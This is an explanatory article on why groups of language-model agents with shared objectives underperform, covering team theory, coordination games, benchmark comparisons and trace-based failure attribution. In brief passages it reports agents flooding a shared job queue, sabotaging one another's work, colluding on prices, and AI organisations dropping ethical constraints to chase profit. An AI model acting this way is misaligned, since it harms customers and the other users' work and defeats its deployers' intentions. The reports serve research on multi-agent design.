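# Aggregation failures in multi-agent systems with shared objectives

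## What a shared objective is and how a group can miss it

A multi-agent system is a group of agents that act in the same environment, and an agent is anything that chooses actions based on what it observes. Older work deals mostly with robots, vehicles and people in firms. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, the agent is usually a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text) together with tools such as a code editor and a prompt that describes its task.

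One person or company often deploys several agents on a single task. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives three reasons for doing so: parts of the task may have to happen separately and at the same time, one agent in charge of everything might face an intractable problem, and if one agent fails, the others can carry on. In many of these groups, an orchestrator, which may be another agent or an ordinary program, splits the task, assigns the parts and collects the results. The agents have a shared objective if they are all trying to raise the same measure of the outcome.

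An aggregation failure occurs when every agent pursues the shared objective, but the group still reaches an outcome that is worse by that objective than one it could have reached.

### The theory of teams

The formal study of such groups began in economics. In *Elements for a Theory of Teams*, Marschak (1955) wanted to analyse organisations mathematically but thought the task too big to take on at once, so he started with "a particularly simple form of organization", the team. He and Roy Radner later wrote the standard book, *Economic Theory of Teams* (1972). Economists often use "team" for any organisation, but Marschak and Radner reserved the word for one whose members have only common interests (*Economic Analysis of Teams*, 2006). Radner (2018) adds that the members control different decisions and may act on different information.

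Groves observed in *Incentives in Teams* (1973) that the standard team problem contains no incentive problem, because the members' interests don't conflict. The remaining difficulty is information. If communication cost nothing, the members could send everything they know to one place and compute the best plan there. Arrow, in *Team Theory and Decentralized Resource Allocation* (1982), credits Marschak with explicitly including the cost of information in the problem. As Arrow states the problem, each agent learns something about the state of the world and then makes its own decision. The designer must choose a decision rule for every agent in advance, so that the rules together give the best expected outcome.

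Arrow's own example shows that "could have reached" is ambiguous. Several managers each know the supply of one resource. Each unit of a joint product needs one unit of every resource, and each resource also has a less valuable use elsewhere. If the managers knew all the supplies, each would send an amount equal to the smallest supply. Without that knowledge, the best rule is for each to send what they have up to a common ceiling, which the designer sets beforehand from the probabilities. Suppose the ceiling is 5 and two managers hold 4 and 9 units. They send 4 and 5, and one unit is wasted. Neither manager has made a mistake, and no other rule does better on average with what they know. A single message would have saved the unit, but whether it was worth sending depends on the effort it would have taken. Anyone who reports an aggregation failure therefore has to say whether they are comparing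 the group with the best it could do with the information each agent had or the best it could do after sharing.

### The best outcome and the stable ones

Two agents each write half of a program. Each must choose the old or the new file format for the data passed between the halves, without seeing the other's choice. Either format works if both agents use it, but the new one is better. The table gives the payoff, which is the same for both agents.

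| | Agent B chooses new | Agent B chooses old |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A chooses new | 10 | 0 |
| Agent A chooses old | 0 | 6 |

This is a common-payoff game: every player receives the same payoff from each combination of actions. The team optimum is the combination of strategies that gives the highest common payoff, here "both new". A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies from which no single agent can gain by changing only its own. (Game theorists say player, strategy and payoff where machine-learning researchers say agent, policy and reward; Yang and Wang (2020), in *An Overview of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning from Game Theoretical Perspective*, treat each pair as interchangeable.)

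In symbols, number the agents 1 to n. Agent i takes an action aᵢ, and all agents receive the payoff u(a₁, …, aₙ). A strategy sᵢ gives a probability to each of agent i's actions. Write s for the whole list of strategies, s₋ᵢ for everyone's except agent i's, and U(s) for the expected payoff. Then:

- t is a team optimum if U(t) ≥ U(s) for every list of strategies s.
- e is a Nash equilibrium if U(eᵢ, e₋ᵢ) ≥ U(sᵢ, e₋ᵢ) for every agent i and every strategy sᵢ.

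A team optimum does at least as well as every other list of strategies. It is therefore also an equilibrium, which only has to do at least as well as the lists that differ from it in one agent's strategy. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) traces this point to Marschak and Radner's book and calls it obvious.

The reverse does not hold, as "both old" shows. If either agent alone switches to the new format, the payoff drops from 6 to 0. Each agent is doing the best it can given what the other does, yet they get 6 rather than the 10 they both want. Control theorists call this weaker property "person-by-person" optimality, a term also used in *When Does Selfishness Align with Team Goals?* (Xu, Parisini and Malikopoulos, 2025). Yang and Wang write that when agents share one objective, each can safely pick whatever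 maximises its own reward. In the file-format game, that is safe only if each agent already expects the other to choose the new format.

If agent A thinks B will choose the new format with probability p, A's expected payoff is 10p from choosing new and 6(1 − p) from choosing old. New is the better choice only when p is above 3/8. At exactly 3/8 A is indifferent, so there is a third equilibrium in which each agent chooses new with probability 3/8. The expected payoff is then 3.75, which is lower than if both agents always chose new or both always chose old.

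Philosophers and game theorists call this structure the Hi-Lo game. Gold and Colman (2018), in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games*, show that making the players care more about each other does not help. Because the two players' payoffs are equal in every cell, a utility that mixes them in any proportion leaves the table unchanged. They also report that virtually all people choose the high option, which standard game theory cannot explain. Their explanation is that people ask "what do we want, and what is my part in it?" instead of "what should I do, given what the other will do?"

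We should therefore not predict "both old" for two people who see this table for the first time. It becomes likely when something gives each agent reason to expect the old format, such as a codebase full of old files, or a period of trial and error in which any agent that tried the new format alone scored 0. The best outcome is also harder to find in larger groups. Emmons and colleagues note that finding the team optimum takes time proportional to the size of the payoff table, which grows exponentially with the number of players. For thirty agents with two options each, the table has over a billion cells, too many to find the best one by inspection.

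### Three meanings of "identical goals"

Agents have a shared objective when they share an outcome measure. People also say that agents have identical goals when their instructions have the same wording or when they run on the same model, but neither of these is a shared objective. Hammond and colleagues distinguish two agents that each want the same single prize, whose objectives are symmetric, from two members of a team that wins or loses together, who have identical preferences over outcomes. A practical check is to ask whether every agent, going by its instructions, would rank two possible outcomes the same way.

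Agents given the same instruction can easily have different objectives. If a hundred prompts each say "Get my job done", "my" refers to a different job in each one, so the agents have a hundred objectives. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes agents that flooded a job queue of limited capacity to get their own jobs through. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. In a pricing game from the same work, between three and eight sellers, each maximising its own profit, matched prices to the penny through a public listings board, even when they couldn't communicate directly. A designer who mistakes such a group for a team may choose the wrong remedy. Adding a communication channel is an obvious way to help a team, but when the sellers had a private one, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round.

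Agents that run the same model don't necessarily share a goal. Anthropic asked three instances of one model to move a program to a new programming language, but gave each instance a different target language. The instances sabotaged one another's work.

Agents that share a model tend to behave similarly, which helps when they need to match but is awkward when they need to differ. Emmons and colleagues describe two identical taxis and two groups of passengers, one going home and one going to work. The payoff is 2 if the taxis serve different groups and 1 if they go to the same one. Taxis that follow the same fixed rule always go to the same group. The best identical strategy is for each taxi to toss a coin, which yields 1.5 on average. This is still an equilibrium, because neither taxi can raise the average by changing its strategy alone.

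*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found something similar in language models. Copies of one model played single-round games without communicating, and each copy was told that the others were the same model. Scores ran from −1 (the worst outcome) through 0 (the weakest symmetric equilibrium) to +1 (the best joint outcome). Several small open-weight models scored above zero when the copies had to make the same choice and below −0.5 when they had to make different ones. The two stronger models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, beat the equilibrium score in nearly all the two-player games, so copies of a capable model can overcome the problem, at least in pairs. The small models did much worse in games with four to six agents, and the researchers did not test the two stronger models in those games because of the cost.

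### Miscoordination among other multi-agent risks

Hammond and colleagues sort the failures of multi-agent systems by the agents' goals and whether the designer wants them to cooperate. Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate among agents with the same goal. Conflict is a failure to cooperate among agents with different goals, as in the job queue, the three quarrelling programmers, and many cases where agents serve different users. Collusion is cooperation where the designer wanted competition, as among the sellers. Hammond and colleagues also list seven risk factors, such as information asymmetries and network effects, that can cause these failures.

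Aggregation failure overlaps heavily with miscoordination but is somewhat broader, since it also includes cases where agents act compatibly but leave part of the task undone or combine their answers badly.

To show that miscoordination happens, the researchers trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on the American convention of pulling over to the right for emergency vehicles and another on the Indian convention of pulling over to the left. The two models failed to clear a path on a shared road in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. The researchers deliberately chose conventions that clash, so the result doesn't indicate how often such failures occur in practice, but it does show that two agents can fail together even when each is competent by its own rules.

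Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to ease as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about others, whereas conflict and collusion may get worse. Anthropic's experiments a year and a half later only partly support the prediction about miscoordination. Newer models did better on several tests, but Anthropic concluded that greater intelligence does not produce coordination by itself.

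### Where the result gets lost, and what a designer can change

Between the objective and the outcome, a group can go wrong in at least five places.

- Part of the goal goes missing when someone divides the work. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, found that agents working on narrow sub-problems dropped ethical constraints that applied to the whole task.
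- The agents' choices do not match, as with the file formats.
- Rewards point individual agents away from the group's result. Xu and colleagues describe vehicles of one carrier that each minimise their own travel cost. The carrier's cost is the sum of theirs, yet a vehicle that ignores the delay it causes to the others will crowd the popular routes.
- Agents hold separate pieces of information and never put them together.
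- The group combines its members' judgments badly, for instance by counting five copies of one mistake as five confirmations.

A designer can rarely tell from the outcome alone which of these happened, though each needs a different repair. If two agents both use the old format, the payoff is 6 whatever the reason. Each may have expected the other to use it, or the orchestrator may have left the new format out of its instructions. Each agent may have earned its reward by passing tests written for the old format, or one agent may have known that the new format was ready and not mentioned it.

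A designer can repair these failures with agent-level interventions, which change the agents' training, the model they run on or their individual instructions, or with system-level interventions, which change how the agents are connected, ordered, informed, checked or combined. In the file-format example, the designer could train both agents to prefer new formats, or leave them unchanged and have agent A choose first and announce its choice. Hammond and colleagues point out that such an announcement is enough when the agents have identical preferences and can communicate, because the leader has no reason to lie and the follower has no reason to deviate.

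Anthropic makes a similar argument from human institutions. Courts, markets and peer review change the incentives around what people tell each other, so that misplaced trust comes to light, without making anyone a better judge of the truth. The two kinds of repair sometimes overlap. Adding "use the new format" to every prompt changes each agent, but the instruction works as a convention and fails if even one prompt lacks it.

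## Comparing the group with a single agent and finding where it fails

A group that solves 55 tasks out of 100 may be doing well or badly. To judge it, a designer needs to know what the same models could have done with the same information and budget in some other arrangement, which means running the other arrangements on the same tasks. Four runs are enough for most purposes:

- (a) One agent gets all the information and the group's whole budget. This is the single-agent baseline.
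- (b) The group's best member works alone, with only the information and the share of the budget it has in the group.
- (c) Independent copies work without exchanging messages, each holding what one member of the group holds, and a fixed rule such as a majority vote merges their answers.
- (d) The group works as designed, with its messages, roles and orchestrator.

Nobody can compute the team optimum for a realistic task, but if (a), (b) or (c) beats (d), the group could have done better. Arrow's ambiguity about "could have reached" also applies here, because (a) shows what was possible once one agent knew everything, while (b) and (c) use only what each agent already held.

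The scores below are invented. Three groups have the same score in run (d), and a designer should treat each of them differently.

| Run (invented scores out of 100) | Audit group | Triage group | Search group |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) One agent, all information, whole budget | 75 | 75 | 45 |
| (b) Best member alone | 35 | 68 | 30 |
| (c) Independent copies, merged answers | 40 | 60 | 42 |
| (d) Interacting group | 55 | 55 | 55 |

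In the audit group, each member holds a different part of a company's records. Messages help, since (d) is 15 points above (c). But one agent with all the records solves 20 more tasks than the group, a gap that some researchers call a collaboration tax. The group probably falls short because a fact never reached the agent who needed it, or because nobody took on part of the job.

Every member of the triage group reads the same notes, and one member is much better than the rest. Merging the members' answers gives a score 8 points lower than that member gets working alone, and discussion lowers it by another 5. A shortfall against the best member is sometimes called a synergy gap. The group needs a better way to weigh its members' answers, and more information would help it little.

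The search group beats all three alternatives, perhaps because there is too much material for one agent to read carefully. The group is worth keeping, though it may not perform as well as it could.

### Making the comparison fair

The budget has to include everything the group uses, including messages and the orchestrator's work, and the single agent has to be allowed to use all of it. If the single agent finishes early, it can make more attempts and keep the best one. Ishfaq and Melo (2026), in *ToMAS*, review earlier comparisons and conclude that this simple method often matches or beats multi-agent designs once budgets are equal. If a designer picks the "best member" in (b) by its score on the test tasks, some of its lead will be luck, so it is safer to choose the agent on one set of tasks and score it on another.

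Chance alone can produce a gap of several points between two systems. *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?* (2026) compares agents on 100 tasks under three protocols, one without coordination and two in which agents can draw on a shared store of one another's experience. The store is empty on the first trial, so the protocols can't make any difference, yet outcomes differed between paired runs on 26 to 39 tasks, depending on the pair. The wins and losses nearly cancelled out, leaving gaps of at most 3 points, but the gaps could have been larger by chance. If 39 tasks go one way or the other at random, the gap between two identical systems has a standard deviation of √39, or about 6 points. A single run of 100 tasks therefore can't establish much about a difference below roughly 12 points.

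Some designers use a group because it is faster, and speed needs a separate comparison. Under Amdahl's law, from computer engineering, s workers can speed up a task by at most 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s), where p is the fraction of the work that can happen in parallel. For five agents, the limit is 3.6 times when p is 0.9 and 1.2 times when p is 0.2. In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) gave teams of one to five agents sets of twenty coding subtasks, assigned in advance. The speed-up averaged 2.19 on the highly parallel sets, well below the limit, and the teams gained almost no speed on the highly serial ones.

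### When groups beat one agent

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports this kind of comparison across 260 configurations, each combining a model, a benchmark and one of five architectures. One architecture was a single agent, as in run (a). In the "independent" architecture, a crude version of run (c), several agents worked separately and a program joined their outputs end to end, without voting or checking. In the other three, the agents interacted. An orchestrator directed the other agents in the centralised architecture, the agents debated in the decentralised one, and the hybrid combined an orchestrator with some direct exchange between agents. The study has no equivalent of run (b).

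The table shows a single agent's average success on each benchmark and the relative change from that average for the weakest and strongest group architectures.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Weakest group | Strongest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +9.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | +5.6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | −19.2% | +1.7% |
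| Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | −14.9% | −2.1% |
| Planning in a crafting game | 56.8% | −70.0% | −39.1% |

These are relative changes, so +80.8% means success rose from 34.9% to 63.1%. The average change over all benchmarks and group architectures was −0.3%, but individual results varied widely.

The two extremes are easy to understand from the logs. To analyse a company, one agent can read the news, another can read the official filings and a third can look at operations, while the orchestrator combines their findings. A single agent working through the same sources in sequence couldn't cover them as broadly. In the crafting game, a single agent looks up a recipe, moves the materials and crafts the object. A centralised group assigned one agent to research the recipe, one to check the inventory and one to craft. The lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory, so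 two of the three jobs were pointless, and the messages about them used up the budget.

Kim and colleagues also report that independent groups amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised groups 4.4 times. It is tempting to read this as 17 times as many wrong answers, but that isn't possible: a single agent already failed on 53% of tasks. The factor is an estimate, made from the tokens in the logs (tokens are the chunks of text a model reads and writes), of how much extra work failures of coordination caused. For wrong answers there is a separate measure, the group's failure rate divided by the single agent's:

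task-level amplification = (1 − group's success rate) / (1 − single agent's success rate)

Independent groups succeeded on 37.0% of tasks on average and single agents on 46.6%, so the ratio of their failure rates is 0.630/0.534, or about 1.2. For centralised groups, which succeeded on 46.3%, the ratio is almost exactly 1. Kim and colleagues give a range of about 1.1 to 1.3 for this measure. They found that the larger factor, 17.2, had no significant direct effect on performance after controlling for other features of the groups. A better explanation for the 17.2 than the paper sometimes gives is that nobody checked the independent agents' outputs before the program joined them. The paper sometimes describes it as mistakes cascading through the group, but these agents never saw each other's work.

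The token budgets may also have been unequal. Kim and colleagues state that they matched the total number of reasoning tokens across architectures. Single agents and centralised groups succeeded about equally often, but the reported rates are 67.7 successes per thousand tokens for single agents and 21.5 for the groups. These rates would be similar if both had used the same number of tokens, so the matched budget probably leaves out some of the tokens used for coordination.

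#### Predicting which architecture will win

Kim and colleagues used these results to fit a formula that predicts performance from the model's general ability, the number of tools, the single agent's score and several measures of coordination. The formula correctly predicted which of the five architectures would be best for 87% of the configurations held out of the fitting, compared with 54% for a formula based on the model's ability alone and 20% for guessing. But it accounted for only about 37% of the variation in held-out scores (cross-validated R² = 0.373).

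The two figures are compatible, because choosing an architecture only requires ranking the options correctly. A formula that put every score 20 points too high would still rank them correctly. But the held-out configurations came from the same six benchmarks as the rest, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that predicting scores on an unfamiliar benchmark is much harder, so the 87% may not hold for a new kind of task. The coordination measures also don't seem to add much, since a formula using only ability, tools and number of agents reached an R² of 0.360.

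According to the paper, extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. The evidence for this rule is weaker than the paper's conclusion suggests. The rule depends on a statistical term showing that the benefit of more agents shrinks as the single agent's score rises. That term was no longer clearly significant after corrections for the small number of benchmarks and the large number of terms tested. The term that remained significant shows only that groups score higher on tasks where single agents score higher. The rule did match 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark on the bug-fixing and command-line tasks. It seems a sensible first guess, especially since a strong single agent leaves less room for improvement, but it doesn't replace testing the group against a single agent. The tests also included no models newer than GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro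 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all from 2025.

### Two agents in one codebase

Kim and colleagues compared whole architectures, while *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) looks closely at pairs of agents. Each of its 652 tasks consists of adding two features to the same open-source software. In the solo condition, one agent writes both. In the cooperative condition, two agents write one feature each on separate machines and can message each other at any time. A program then merges their code, and the pair succeeds only if the result passes the tests for both features. The features usually touch the same lines of code, but the researchers wrote joint solutions to make sure they were compatible.

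GPT-5 solved 315 of the tasks alone and 183 as a pair, a drop of 42%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 307 to 168, a drop of 45%. The 30% average loss in the paper's abstract is on the low side compared with these drops and with the 41% loss across all five models tested, which comes from an appendix that adjusts for task difficulty.

In the conference version of the paper, Khatua and colleagues also report that pairs of human developers solved 9 out of 10 tasks under the same constraints, so the tasks can still be solved when two people share them. On tasks where each agent could write its own feature, the best models still failed as pairs about half the time, so a lack of coding skill can't be the whole explanation.

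Agents used up to a fifth of their steps on messages, which reduced clashing edits but did not significantly raise the success rate. The agents were reasonably good at agreeing on who would edit which lines, but much worse at agreeing on what the code should do. In one case, two agents agreed on line ranges but never discussed the values their functions would use. Researchers read 50 failed runs by hand and attributed 42% to an agent ignoring what its partner had clearly announced, 32% to broken promises, and 26% to poor communication.

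On a subset of 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some of this drop may occur simply because each extra agent adds another feature that has to pass. But if features pass independently, 68.6% for two agents would imply about 57% for three and 47% for four, so the actual drop is steeper than the added features alone would explain.

#### Results with newer models

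The gap has narrowed for at least one newer model. CooperBench (2026) reports that in tests from May, GPT-5.5 solved 56% of the tasks alone and 51% as a pair sharing a version-control system. The pair reached 61% when one agent was the lead, responsible for combining both features. In 72% of the failures by pairs without a lead, the merged program was too broken for any test to start, a problem that had little to do with the logic of the code. In about a third of all pairs, the two agents had copied so many of each other's changes that they submitted identical code, often with one feature missing.

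Claude Opus 4.6 showed no such improvement. In *Relic* (2026), a single agent solved 26 of 47 tasks, while an ordinary pair solved 13. Pairs using the paper's method of organising the work solved 28. The gain of two tasks over the single agent could easily be due to chance, but the fall from 26 to 13 is harder to explain that way.

The most recent results come from Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*. They imagine two developers who each give a request to their own agent without telling the other. Some pairs of requests are complementary, meaning that the two pieces of code have to share an interface. In "contradictory" pairs, the obvious ways of fulfilling the requests clash, although a joint solution exists. The table shows how often Claude Opus 4.8 satisfied both requests, across 85 tasks in total.

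| Arrangement | Contradictory | Complementary |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% |
| Two agents at once, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% |
| Two agents at once, told that the other exists | 26% | 60% |
| Two agents at once, with messages | 20% | 63% |
| The same, but each agent sees both requests | 56% | 83% |
| Two agents, one after the other | 54% | 77% |

The agents in most of these rows don't strictly share an objective, since each knows only its own developer's request. They do in the fifth row, where Mediratta and colleagues showed both agents both requests and told them to solve the whole problem together. There the pair came close to the single agent, although it used 2.7 times as many tokens on the contradictory tasks. For this model, most of the loss seems to come from each agent not knowing the other half of the goal. Six set-ups with weaker open-weight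 models did less well with the same information, averaging 48% on contradictory tasks against 60% for a single agent.

### A search in which the group found more

Finding security flaws suits a group better, because an agent that misses one flaw doesn't spoil the others' work. Anthropic gave each of 45 copies of Claude Mythos Preview the same prompt, its own machine and access to a shared forum, and asked them to search 15 open-source projects. The agents reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided which were new and valid. For comparison, other copies searched independently, each in a part of the code that Anthropic had assigned to it.

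The group found 266 flaws and the independent agents found 21, but the group also used 27 million tokens against their 6.5 million. Per million tokens, the group found about 10 flaws and the independent agents about 3. This comparison still favours the group, which could search anywhere, while the independent agents were told to stay within each project's core directories. About half of the flaws the group found were outside those directories. Within them, the two methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw.

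This compares runs (c) and (d), but the budget and the search area changed along with the interaction. It may show that letting agents decide where to look helps a lot, which independent agents could also do, but it does not show that communication made the agents better at finding flaws. To separate the effect of communication from the effect of that freedom, Anthropic would need to give the independent agents 27 million tokens and let them search all 15 projects. Without a forum, they might well search the same places repeatedly.

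It is still useful to run both methods, because the independent agents found 9 flaws that the group missed, on a quarter of the budget. Only 12 flaws were found by both. Anthropic also saw agents in the group build their own tools and specialise in particular kinds of flaw, and it expects such groups to do better than independent agents in future.

### Finding the fault in the record

When a comparison shows that a group is underperforming, the next step is to read its traces, the full logs of what the agents wrote and did. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduced the list of failures that most later work uses. Human experts read traces of failed runs, described what had gone wrong, grouped the descriptions and revised the definitions until different readers largely agreed on how to label each trace, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 (0 is chance agreement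 and 1 is perfect). A language model then used the definitions to label many more traces. The public dataset contains 1,642 traces from seven frameworks for building groups of agents.

The list has 14 kinds of failure in three categories. Some are specification failures, such as an agent disobeying its role. Others are misalignment between agents, such as one agent ignoring what another told it. The rest are verification failures, such as a group stopping before anyone has checked the result.

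The labels are useful for sorting failures but can mislead if taken as explanations. Ishfaq and Melo examined 423 traces with a label from the category of misalignment between agents. They set aside 258 of them because, in those runs, one model solved mathematics problems while the other "agent" was a program that only executed code. Something had gone wrong between the two, but the program had no beliefs or plans for the model to misunderstand. A designer who relied on the raw count might have spent months training agents to understand each other. Ishfaq and Melo checked only eight of the traces for this setup, and found it in all eight.

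#### Naming the agent and the step

Reading traces by hand is slow, so researchers have tried to automate it. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the usual setup. A trace is a list of steps h₁ to hₙ, each the output of one agent. Human annotators mark the earliest step whose error made the run fail, and the method has to find that step from the trace. Step accuracy is how often the method picks that step. Agent accuracy is how often it picks a step by the right agent, which is easier because one agent may take many steps.

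Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) introduced Who&When, the standard test for locating errors, in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* It contains 184 failed runs. They asked language models to find the error by reading the whole trace at once, by going through it step by step, or by repeatedly halving it. The best accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the agent responsible and 14.2% for identifying the step where the error occurred. Methods have improved since then, but *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) still reports markedly lower accuracy for steps than for agents with every method it compares. Long traces are particularly hard because the error may be far from its visible consequences.

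Part of the difficulty comes from asking for one exact step. *DeFA* (2026) notes that some traces in a newer dataset have several acceptable answers, and it also gives credit for answers within one or three steps of the marked error. A near miss is often good enough in practice, because a designer who knows that the trouble started around step 40 has much less to read.

#### What a trace leaves out

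Saying that a step caused a failure is a claim about what would have happened without that step, which a trace does not record. When both agents in the file-format game choose the old format, changing any single step in their trace would not improve the outcome. No method can attribute this failure to one agent, because it results from the combination of their choices.

Omissions cause a similar problem. If an agent knew that the new format was ready and never mentioned it, no line in the log contains the error. An annotator has to imagine the missing message and decide at which step the agent should have sent it.

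A collection of failed runs also lacks a comparison group. Finding an unanswered question in 40% of failures, for example, would mean little if 40% of successes contained one too. Khatua and colleagues partly addressed this problem by comparing runs that ended in clashing edits with runs that didn't. Edits clashed in 29.4% of runs when an agent sent a plan in its first message, against 51.5% otherwise, and the difference held at nearly every level of difficulty. But the agents chose whether to plan, so learning whether planning helps would take an experiment that requires it in a randomly chosen half of the runs.

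### Changing one thing and running it again

An experiment can provide the evidence of cause that a trace lacks. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, a dataset built from successful runs. Each run was given an error at a known step, allowed to continue, and kept only if it then failed, which produced 12,326 failed runs. Inserted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, and the data can reveal the answer in other ways. *BLADE* (2026), for example, removes the dataset's own notes on where the errors are before testing any method. A single changed outcome is also limited evidence that the inserted error caused the failure, because two runs of equivalent systems can disagree on a quarter of their tasks or more. Repeating the runs several times with and without the error would settle whether it made the difference.

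A designer can run the same kind of test on a real group by changing one suspected cause at a time. For example, a designer who suspects that an agent lacked a fact can give it that fact. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) reports a test of this kind, in which one agent's work depended on a change that another was making. Without notice of the change, every model failed every time. With notice, the strongest models always adapted, and a small model did so 60% of the time. The strongest models had therefore lacked only the information, while the small one also sometimes failed to act on it.

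The first way to check whether agents are failing at their own parts is to test each part separately. Mediratta and colleagues did this for the failures of Claude Opus 4.8. When a single agent with both requests failed, the reason was nearly always that its code didn't do what the tests required. In 58% of the failures by two agents working at once on contradictory tasks, each agent's code passed its own tests, but no way of merging the two passed both sets.

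Mediratta and colleagues then gave the agents the tests, which removes most of the difficulty of writing correct code. On the contradictory tasks, the single agent's success rate rose from 62% to 98%. The success rate of two agents working at the same time, each with the tests for its own request, rose from 16% to 38%. Better individual work helped the pair, but most of their remaining failures came from how their two pieces of code fitted together.

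## Dividing the work without dropping part of the goal

The pairs of agents that Mediratta and colleagues tested did badly mainly because each agent knew only half of the goal. An orchestrator can cause the same problem when it splits up a single task. Suppose the goal is to raise sales without misleading customers. The work of raising sales is easy to divide, since nearly every job contributes to it. The rule against misleading customers is a constraint, a condition that the whole result has to meet, and it may not belong to any one job. If each agent is told only about its share of the sales work, no agent is checking that the result follows the rule.

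### A limit that every part respects and the whole breaks

In a hypothetical example, a company wants a program that answers as many customer questions correctly as possible and replies within 2 seconds. An orchestrator has one agent build the part that searches the help pages, another the part that drafts answers, and a third the part that checks drafts for mistakes. It tells each agent to make its part as accurate as possible while keeping it under 1 second. Each agent finds it can build either a thorough version or a quick one.

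| Part | Thorough version | Quick version | Right answers lost per 100 if quick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 0.8 s | 0.5 s | 6 |
| Drafting | 0.9 s | 0.4 s | 3 |
| Screening | 0.7 s | 0.5 s | 1 |

All three agents build the thorough version, and each part passes the 1-second check. The assembled program takes 2.4 seconds, which breaks the limit. Checking that each part takes less than 1 second ensures only that the total is below 3 seconds.

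These agents no longer share an objective, since the drafting agent's instructions favour thorough drafting even when it makes the whole program too slow.

The best solution is to use quick drafting and leave the other two parts thorough. The program then takes 1.9 seconds and loses 3 right answers per 100. To find this solution, someone must know how much time each version of the three parts takes and how many right answers it loses. Without that knowledge, the orchestrator can still keep the program within the limit by giving each agent a share of the 2 seconds. Equal shares of 0.67 seconds force every agent to build the quick version, so the program takes 1.4 seconds and loses 10 right answers per 100. Like the ceiling in Arrow's example, fixed shares need no messages but are wasteful. Shares of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.7 seconds would have been ideal, but the orchestrator could only have known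 that after the agents had done much of the work.

Writing "the program must reply within 2 seconds" in every prompt wouldn't be enough. The drafting agent knows that its own part takes 0.9 seconds, but it can't tell whether the other two parts will be quick, for a total of 1.9 seconds, or thorough, for a total of 2.4. Wu and Gong (2026) use this kind of argument in *Beyond Single-Agent Alignment* to prove a general result about sequences of actions that together break a rule, although each action is acceptable given what the acting agent knows. No check that relies on one agent's knowledge alone can reliably catch such a sequence. The theorem follows almost directly from the definition, but it does rule out fixing the problem by making each agent more careful without giving it more information.

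A constraint such as "Never send customer records outside the company" is easier to handle than the time limit because it holds for the whole task if every agent obeys it, so the orchestrator can copy it into each prompt. Other constraints, such as not revealing private information through combined answers, are harder than the time limit because there is no quantity to divide among the agents. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) describes a company in which one agent can match customer numbers to names, another can match them to purchases, and a third holds insurance claims. Each agent will answer a question that looks harmless, but someone who combines the answers learns that John, who has no diagnosed heart condition, is monitoring himself for one.

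### Twelve tasks that set business against ethics

Shen and colleagues ran the fullest test of whether groups drop constraints in practice. They compared single agents with "AI organisations", groups whose members have different roles, communicate and work towards a common goal. In each of their 12 tasks, a business goal conflicts with an ethical one. For the main results, they used Claude Opus 4.1, a model from August 2025, as the single agent and as every member of the group.

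Ten of the tasks are consulting jobs, which Shen and colleagues each based on enforcement actions by a different US federal agency. In one job, a bank wants to raise its profits from consumer loans by 25% within 18 months, and notes that its most profitable customers include lower-income households and some minority communities. Countrywide Financial paid $335 million to settle charges of discriminatory lending in a similar situation. The group has managers, specialists and interns who email one another, and a communication director who writes the final proposal. The single agent gets a list of the same roles and must simulate a discussion among them before it writes. Shen and colleagues ran each job 15 times.

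Seven language models from different companies graded the proposals, giving each a business score and an ethics score from 1 to 7. For the business score, they used criteria from consulting competitions, such as whether the recommendations were specific and how much money they would bring in. For the ethics score, they used eight questions adapted from Claude's constitution, the document that Anthropic trains its models to follow. Shen and colleagues averaged each score across the seven models and rescaled it to run from 0 to 1.

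The other two tasks are programming jobs, with 50 runs each. In one, the program must recommend 50 news articles that get as many views as possible while keeping misinformation low, but false articles in the data tend to get more views. In the other, it must decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, when treating a patient costs eight times as much as discharging one. A project manager agent splits the job into tickets, and coding agents write the parts. These tasks needed no graders because the researchers could run the finished program on new data and measure the views, false articles, costs and missed cases.

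On average, the groups did better than single agents on the business goal and worse on ethics in both kinds of task. For the bank, Shen and colleagues report that the single agent scored 0.1 on business and 1.0 on ethics, while the group scored 0.8 on business and 0.35 on ethics. The single agent called the request predatory and proposed programmes to improve customers' finances, while the group proposed finding customers in low-income zip codes and automatically offering them refinancing.

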